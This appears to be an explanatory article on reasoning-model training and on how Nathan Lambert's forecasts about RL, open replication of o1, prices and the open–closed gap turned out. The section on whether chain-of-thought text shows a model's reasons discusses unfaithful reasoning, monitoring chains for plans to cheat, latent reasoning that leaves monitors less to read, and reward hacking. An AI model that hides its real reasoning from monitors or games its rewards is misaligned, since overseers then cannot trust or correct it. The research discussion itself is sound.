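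They blamed GRPO's clipping for strengthening the habit. With a typical limit of ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities alike, but clipping blocks more of the increases for rare tokens, so the model drifts towards what it already does most. Lambert reports that tests without clipping supported this. The far looser limit in R1's first RL stage would allow a much smaller effect.

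Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model, since a model that is usually right gives fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes evidence that Qwen had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model.

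Memorisation can't fully explain why random rewards raise scores. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and random rewards still raised the average score by 26.8 points at one checkpoint. But the effect was erratic, as four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, and only three of the twelve checkpoints from the same phase of training gained more than 10 points on average.

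Low baseline scores may also inflate the reported gains from RL. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had understated how good the models were before training. The prompt template alone can cause this. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its usual template and 69.0% with none. This 18.4-point gain, without any training, is about as large as the gain from random rewards.

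Lambert took the study as support for what he calls the elicitation theory, that post-training mostly extracts useful behaviour a model already has. The study undermines small experiments on Qwen as evidence that RL teaches reasoning. He did not think it undermined RL at the scale leading labs use, which he expected to teach new behaviours eventually. He guessed that post-training had taken 1–3% of o1's total computation and 10–30% of o3's, but said he had no evidence for these numbers.

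### New abilities, or better use of old ones

Researchers usually test the elicitation theory with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is right. Suppose a model answers a problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times. Its pass@1 is 4/16, or 25%. Of the 1,820 ways to pick 4 of the 16 answers, 495 include no right answer, so its pass@4 is 1 − 495/1,820, or about 73%. A high pass@k at large k means the model can solve the problem, even if it seldom does.

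Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL. They tested Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics benchmarks, and ran similar tests on programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models scored higher when given a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

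In a hypothetical example, a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

Yue and colleagues checked that the base models weren't guessing. One base model produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved. They concluded that the base model limits what current RL can reach. Distillation from R1, by contrast, raised a model's results at every k, because the model could learn methods from R1.

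That conclusion now looks too strong. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that RL made some of them solvable while the model stopped solving other problems. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), GRPO newly solved 5.4% of problems and lost 6.3%, so the total can fall even when the model gains problems. But a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the "new" problems occasionally.

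RL sometimes increases the number of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a small OLMo 2 model through RL on grade-school mathematics. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still argue that RL elicits existing ability, because the base model could already solve nearly all the problems and its internal signals of reasoning errors did not become clearer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines the internals of other models and reports 13 features linked to reasoning that became active only during RL.

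In the clearest experiment, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided the problem of unknown pretraining data by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran RL on problems of various lengths, and counted an answer as right only if every step was right. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but not pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could only sometimes solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems beyond the pretraining range.

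So both sides can be right about different problems. RL mostly makes a model more reliable at familiar tasks, and can extend its range when the training problems are just hard enough. The models in that experiment were tiny, and none of these studies tests RL at the scale of o3. Lambert still listed the question as open in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a 2026 lecture for his textbook.

### Which base models can learn this way

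In his January 2025 Interconnects post on R1, Lambert suspected that R1-Zero's training would fail on older base models whose pretraining data contained no instructions with answers, because they wouldn't follow the template that specified the format of R1-Zero's responses. He thought even a little instruction data would be enough, and OLMo 2's late training included some.

Mao and colleagues came close to testing this by running RL on OLMo 2 at different points in its pretraining. At an early checkpoint, after 34 billion tokens, correct rewards raised the arithmetic score by an average of only 0.4 points. At the end of the main phase, after 3.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text, they raised it by 79.5 points from a starting score of 2.5%. The model had not yet trained on the selected, task-focused data used in the later phase. V3-Base is also hard to reconcile with Lambert's explanation.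 It was the least inclined of the six models Liu and colleagues tested to answer a question without a template, yet R1-Zero's training still worked on it.

Still, the right data helps a weak model. Liu and colleagues applied RL to three versions of Llama-3.2-3B and averaged the scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Pretraining | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| With added mathematical text | 6.0 | 14.8 |
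| With added mathematical text, then questions with answers | 0.1 | 20.7 |

The last row fits Lambert's idea well, although the added questions also taught more mathematics. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tried the method on a range of base models and found that it fails when the problems are too hard for the model. This is to be expected, since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question if all its answers are wrong. Lambert was probably right that older models would struggle, but general ability seems to matter at least as much as instruction data. In his 2026 lecture, he describes the requirement more broadly, as a "capability floor" that models reached in about 2024.

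### Beyond mathematics and code

In a post on 28 January 2025, Lambert argued that reasoning training would generalize, because chain of thought suits the way language models process information in any subject and because learning to spend more computation on harder problems is a general skill. He forecast that within three years reasoning models would be superhuman in fields with checkable answers and would have clearly better peak performance than other models in many fields without such answers, though they would cost more to run. He expected ample evidence by the end of 2025.

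The forecast for fields where answers can be checked has held up well. Yue and colleagues opened their NeurIPS 2025 talk by citing AI medals in international mathematics and programming contests, and AI systems have since solved research problems in mathematics that human experts had failed to solve for decades.

In other fields it is harder to tell what caused the progress. Lambert pointed to R1's high places on leaderboards for creative writing and humour, but DeepSeek had also trained R1 on general examples and human preferences. The scores for each stage suggest that this additional training mattered a lot, since the Arena-Hard score fell after RL on reasoning problems and jumped only in the final stage, which added general requests. Lambert's other example was OpenAI's use of a language model to judge whether answers followed its safety policies. This shows that developers can extend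 the method to a subject without exact answers, but not that skill in mathematics carries over by itself.

There is some evidence of carry-over. In a 2026 lecture, Lambert cites two projects in which RL on text alone improved a model's performance on images. But he also notes that developers now routinely mix checkable rewards with written marking criteria and other signals. *Olmo 3* (2025) even describes RL on general chat directly from a base model. A model trained this way may well write better essays, as Lambert forecast, but that would not show that practice in mathematics was the reason. Testing this would require training two copies of a model that differed only in RL on mathematics and code, and comparing their essays.

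Lambert also said that Anthropic "may never explicitly have" a reasoning model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called reasoning part of a continuous spectrum. Less than a month later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could answer immediately or think at length first, and called it a hybrid reasoning model. Lambert was wrong about the label but right that Anthropic would not treat reasoning as a separate kind of model. DeepSeek later merged its two model lines in the same way.

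### Whether the text shows the model's reasons

Lambert sees a chain of thought as a way to create the right context for the final answer, and he thinks the most readable version may not work best. If that is its purpose, it need not be an accurate account of how the model reached the answer. In *The state of reasoning*, Lambert (2024) asked why a model's reasoning should have to look like a human's. In his April 2025 post, he quoted Anthropic's finding that models "very often make decisions based on factors that they don't explicitly discuss" and said that he had expected it.

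This follows from the training, which gave R1-Zero the same reward for a misleading chain that ended in the right answer as for an honest one. R1's more pleasant, conversational style doesn't solve the problem, because it can make a chain look more like a sincere explanation than it is.

If a model writes down a plan to cheat on a test, a person or program reading its chain of thought can catch it. But an innocent-looking chain is weak evidence that the model is safe, and Anthropic itself warned against basing strong safety arguments on it. Lambert's account of why long reasoning helps suggests that monitoring should work best when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing down intermediate results, because the text then has to contain some of the reasoning that produces the answer. A bias that affects a simple choice may not appear in the text.

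Lambert was enthusiastic about research on latent reasoning, which could remove even that advantage because the model works with compressed internal representations instead of words, leaving a monitor much less to read. Rewarding the steps as well as the answer might help preserve the advantage. Zhang and colleagues found that doing so made their models' reasoning more faithful to the correct solution and reduced reward hacking, but they had generated every problem themselves and so knew what each step should be. They also checked only whether the written steps were correct, not whether the model had relied on them.

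## His predictions about open replication and what happened

"Replicating o1" can mean matching its scores, releasing the weights of a comparable model, publishing working code and data for the RL stage, or publishing everything from pretraining onward. A project can publish all its RL code and still score far below o1, and a company can release a model as good as o1 without giving anyone the means to train another.

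DeepSeek matched the scores and released the weights. R1's MIT licence lets anyone use the model, build on it and train on its outputs. But as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out, R1 isn't truly open source because DeepSeek didn't release the training data. How accurate Lambert's predictions were depends a good deal on which kind of replication he meant.

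### The September 2024 forecast

In his September 2024 post on Interconnects, Lambert expected open replication of o1 to be "harder than it was for ChatGPT". OpenAI hid the chains of thought, so nobody could train on them. At the time, he believed that o1 searched as it answered, so he thought a copy would need good process reward models. He guessed that OpenAI had paid skilled annotators to write out reasoning paths. He thought a few thousand such examples would be enough to bring out the behaviour but would be "extremely expensive". RL might then take hundreds of thousands of examples, with each answer costing 10 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, which only a few organisations could afford.

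R1 matched o1's scores four months later without process reward models. DeepSeek used a few thousand starting examples, as Lambert had expected, but produced them mostly with its own models. He was closer on how much computation RL would take. R1-Zero generated 5.3 million answers during its RL run, and DeepSeek already had a very large base model. In his 2026 lecture, Lambert reports that generating answers for Olmo 3's RL took 5 to 14 times as much computation as updating the model.

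By December 2024 he had given up the search hypothesis but was still cautious about replications of o1. In his NeurIPS talk, published by Interconnects, he called the early reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen "relatives" of o1 and said they were much narrower. DeepSeek's model sometimes answered a coding question by saying it was only supposed to work on maths or code. He said that nobody else had OpenAI's infrastructure for RL on this scale and that building it would "take a while"; DeepSeek released R1 about six weeks later.

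### What followed R1

The day after R1's release, Lambert predicted on Interconnects "huge amounts of progress in 2025 and more of it in the open". This came true almost at once. Within a week, Lambert and Brand's *The latest open artifacts (#6)* (2025) listed a public set of 17,000 R1 reasoning chains, code for R1-style RL on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a Hugging Face project to collect such recipes. They called this the "Alpaca era" of reasoning models, after the model that Stanford researchers had trained cheaply on OpenAI outputs in 2023. By 21 April, in *The latest open artifacts (#9)*, they called another R1 distillation "no longer that exciting".

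R1 had removed one of the obstacles Lambert saw in September. It powered the first consumer chatbot to show its full chain of thought, according to Williams (2025), in *The best Chinese open-weight models*, so anyone could now collect long reasoning chains to train on. Lambert wrote, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) that November, that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to come close to the best open models.

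Four releases from 2025 show how far each kind of replication got. Hu, Zhang and colleagues repeated R1-Zero's training in public (*Open-Reasoner-Zero*, 2025). Alibaba described its new models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Guha, Marten and colleagues built a public dataset for teaching models to reason by imitation (*OpenThoughts*, 2025). Lambert's own team at Ai2 released *Olmo 3*. OpenAI's o1, the baseline for comparing these releases, scored 79.2% on the 2024 AIME.

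| Model | First release | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | What the developers opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | February | 48.1 | 36.0 | Weights, RL code and RL data |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April | 85.7 | 81.5 | Weights |
| OpenThinker3-7B | June | 69.0 | 53.3 | Weights and SFT data (it had no RL stage) |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | November (as Olmo 3) | 80.6 | 78.1 | Everything from pretraining on |

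Qwen3 beat o1's AIME score, and its larger models were trained in much the same four stages as R1. Alibaba explained the recipe and released models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters for anyone to use. But nobody outside the company could rebuild them, because it did not release the 36 trillion tokens of pretraining data.

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on what makes a good set of reasoning examples. QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, produced more useful examples than R1, even though R1 scored higher. Filtering out wrong answers brought no significant gain, although DeepSeek had kept only correct ones. Choosing questions from one or two good sources and sampling up to 16 answers to each did help. Lambert had been right in September to call the starting data crucial, but a downloadable model could now generate it.

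Olmo 3 is the only one of the four that meets the strictest definition. Ai2 released the data, code and checkpoints from every stage, so a researcher can trace a reasoning chain back to the training data. The scores in the table are for Olmo 3.1, a later version with a longer RL run. It scores about the same as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, 7.2 points higher on the 2025 AIME, and 9.8 points lower on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Ai2 used about a sixth as many training tokens as Alibaba.

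The original 32B model took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. About 47 of those days went on the base model and 9 on everything after it. This split helps explain why so many groups could join in once good base models were free to download. The total leaves out any major research before the final recipe.

In mid-2026, Lambert called his own model, Olmo 3, late and "pretty rigid" in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a conversation with a colleague from the project. His team had added reasoning to the existing Tülu 3 recipe instead of rebuilding R1's, which was easier but, he thought, left less room for improvement. Timbers replied that a gap of about nine months after R1 was "not bad". Lambert also said that the SFT examples for Olmo 3, a fully open model, came largely from Qwen and DeepSeek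 models, whose own training data is secret.

### Whether researchers skipped R1-Zero

Lambert predicted that "most, if not all" researchers would skip the R1-Zero step, since R1 could now supply the reasoning examples. Open-Reasoner-Zero, by Hu and colleagues at the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, appeared four weeks later, on 18 February 2025. The team started from Qwen2.5-32B, the same base model DeepSeek had used for its own RL-only test at that size. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, with no reward for format.

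Their model scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME against 47.0% for DeepSeek's, 92.2% against 91.6% on MATH-500, and 55.5% against 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. These leads are tiny (the first is a third of an AIME question), but an outside group had reproduced DeepSeek's result and published everything needed to repeat the RL. The model is a much weaker replication of o1, which scored over 30 points higher on the AIME.

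Hu and colleagues' replication may have used nearly twice as many answers as DeepSeek's 32B run, although they stress that it needed only a tenth of the training steps. Each of their steps used 128 questions with 64 answers apiece, or 8,192 answers, so 1,200 steps come to about 9.8 million. R1-Zero used 512 answers per step. If DeepSeek's 32B run did the same, its 10,000 steps come to about 5.1 million.

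They also used PPO instead of GRPO and dropped the KL term. PPO worked well when they gave every token full credit for the final reward, but became unstable when they slightly discounted the reward for earlier tokens. That supports Lambert's view that developers can swap one RL algorithm for another if they set it up properly.

Many others tried R1-Zero's method as well, as in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, and Lambert's own team released a set of Olmo 3 RL-Zero models so that researchers could study RL on a base model whose pretraining data they could inspect. As a forecast about research, then, his prediction was wrong. (In the same post he had urged people to study RL on base models further, so he may have meant only those trying to build a good model.)

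His prediction was mostly right for those builders. Qwen3's flagship and Olmo 3 Think both begin with SFT on long reasoning chains. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, may be an exception, since in Lambert's outline its RL starts directly from a base model.

Repeating R1-Zero at its original size also took much longer. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, note that most earlier studies had used small models because large ones require so much computing power. They ran RL on a base model with a trillion parameters, which learned from fewer examples and scored higher than a version with 104 billion. Like DeepSeek, they found that RL alone produced chains that were long and hard to read. They fixed this with a method similar to R1's. They collected the model's shortest correct answers, had the model trim them, fine-tuned the base model on the result and then ran RL again.

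### Small models

Lambert thought R1's kind of training would probably work in time on "something like Llama 5 or 6 8B". Meta was then on Llama 3, so he was allowing for two or three more generations. But it worked on a model of similar size about three months later, when the Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-7B at the end of April 2025. The RL-trained version beat o1-mini on the AIME and on programming problems. Xiaomi had designed the pretraining with reasoning in mind, and in his lecture Lambert credits that choice with determining how far the RL could go.

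RL alone still did little for small models when it started from ordinary base models. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 7B model scored 17.9% on the 2024 AIME, and its 1.5B model scored 3.5%. OpenThinker3-7B reached 69.0% by imitation alone, although it started from a model that could already follow instructions. The Qwen team also distilled its smaller models, and reports that this gave better results than RL with less computation. Small models therefore gained the ability sooner than Lambert expected, but most of them learned it from larger models.

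### Prices

When R1 came out, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much, and $3 and $12 for the cheaper o1-mini. Lambert wrote that o1-mini cost almost ten times as much as R1, but it cost about five and a half times as much. He predicted a price war like the one over Mixtral in 2023. Mixtral was an open-weight model, so any hosting company could sell access to it and undercut its competitors.

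Prices did fall. OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after R1 at $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, and in June 2025 it cut o3 from $10 and $40 to $2 and $8. After that cut, o3 cost less than a seventh as much per token as o1, a weaker model. R1 may not have forced the cuts, since better hardware and software also make models cheaper to run. The cost of an answer also depends on the length of the reasoning chain, and some models write far longer chains than others.

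The competition between hosting companies has not lasted. In November 2026 Lambert (2026) wrote in *Interconnects* that there was "little margin competition on open-weight models". Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much computing capacity that the companies hosting open models struggled to get chips, and those that had chips could charge well above cost. He had written in October that shrinking margins would show that the open-model economy was starting to work. He was right about the direction of prices in 2025, but free weights have not made reasoning a cheap commodity.

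### How the recipe moved on

In his 2026 lecture, Lambert concludes that "RL basics were quickly replicated in open-source codebases and data". He works in this field, and his list of tools includes Ai2's code, but the record supports him, since public code and data for an R1-Zero-style run existed within a month of R1's release.

By then, developers were turning from mathematics problems to agents, which use tools over many steps. A model that is good at one is not necessarily good at the other. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that OpenThinker3-7B averages 0.6 on a set of agent benchmarks, compared with 26.0 for Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model of similar size.

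The training changed too. In the mid-2026 review on Interconnects, Lambert describes a newer pattern called multi-teacher on-policy distillation:

1. Train several specialist models, for example one for mathematics, one for code and one for web search. Each goes through SFT and then RL in its own subject.
2. Have a single general model, the student, write its own answers to questions from all these subjects.
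3. Pass each answer to the specialist in that subject, which works out how likely it would have been to write each token.
4. Train the student to bring its own probabilities closer to the specialist's.

Suppose the student is adding primes and writes 17 + 11 = 29. The student gave "29" a probability of 60%, while the mathematics specialist gives it 1%. The penalty at that token is the natural logarithm of 0.60 ÷ 0.01, or about 4.1. It is zero wherever the two models give a token the same probability. Developers thus got from a specialist model some of the detailed feedback that Lambert had once expected from process reward models.

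Xiaomi introduced the method with MiMo-V2-Flash at the end of 2025, using about six specialist models. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten in 2026. Lambert gives three reasons for its spread. First, mixing many subjects in one RL run eventually makes a model worse at some as it gets better at others. Second, specialists take few resources to train, and separate teams can train them at the same time. Third, researchers had learned more about how to do on-policy distillation. Dividing the work among teams helps large companies most, and he thinks Olmo 3's recipe stayed simple partly because Ai2 had limited ability to organise work on that scale.

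It isn't clear that the new method is necessary. Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1 do not appear to use it, and Timbers did not know how much better it was than ordinary SFT on the specialists' answers. Nvidia also found that it couldn't simply combine specialists trained in very different ways. Lambert wants Nvidia to release its specialists so that others can study the problem. Until someone releases such models, outsiders can't easily test this part of the published 2026 recipes.

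### The gap in December 2026

On his podcast of 2 December 2026, Lambert explained how he measures how far open models trail closed ones. He compares scores on a general index of ability, finds the latest leading closed model that the open model has surpassed, and counts the time since that closed model was released. By this measure, the best Chinese open-weight models are four to six months behind. American ones have usually been eight or nine months behind, though Amazon's Ergo, released the day before the podcast, was only six.

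R1 came four months after o1, so by this measure the best open models are about as far behind as they were then, or slightly further. But the result depends heavily on the index. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third or fourth among all models on the Artificial Analysis index. Days later, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index with harder scientific and office tasks, and eight closed models ranked above Kimi. Lambert thought the old version had overrated open models, because their developers train partly towards well-known benchmarks. He also warned that the new version might underrate them for the routine work in which they compete best.

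His measure covers scores but not how much a developer lets others do with a model. On the same podcast, his co-host Florian Brand said developers had moved to permissive licences after R1 but were now switching to ones that require larger businesses to share revenue. Amazon released Ergo under such a licence. Nvidia and the American company Thinking Machines still use permissive licences.
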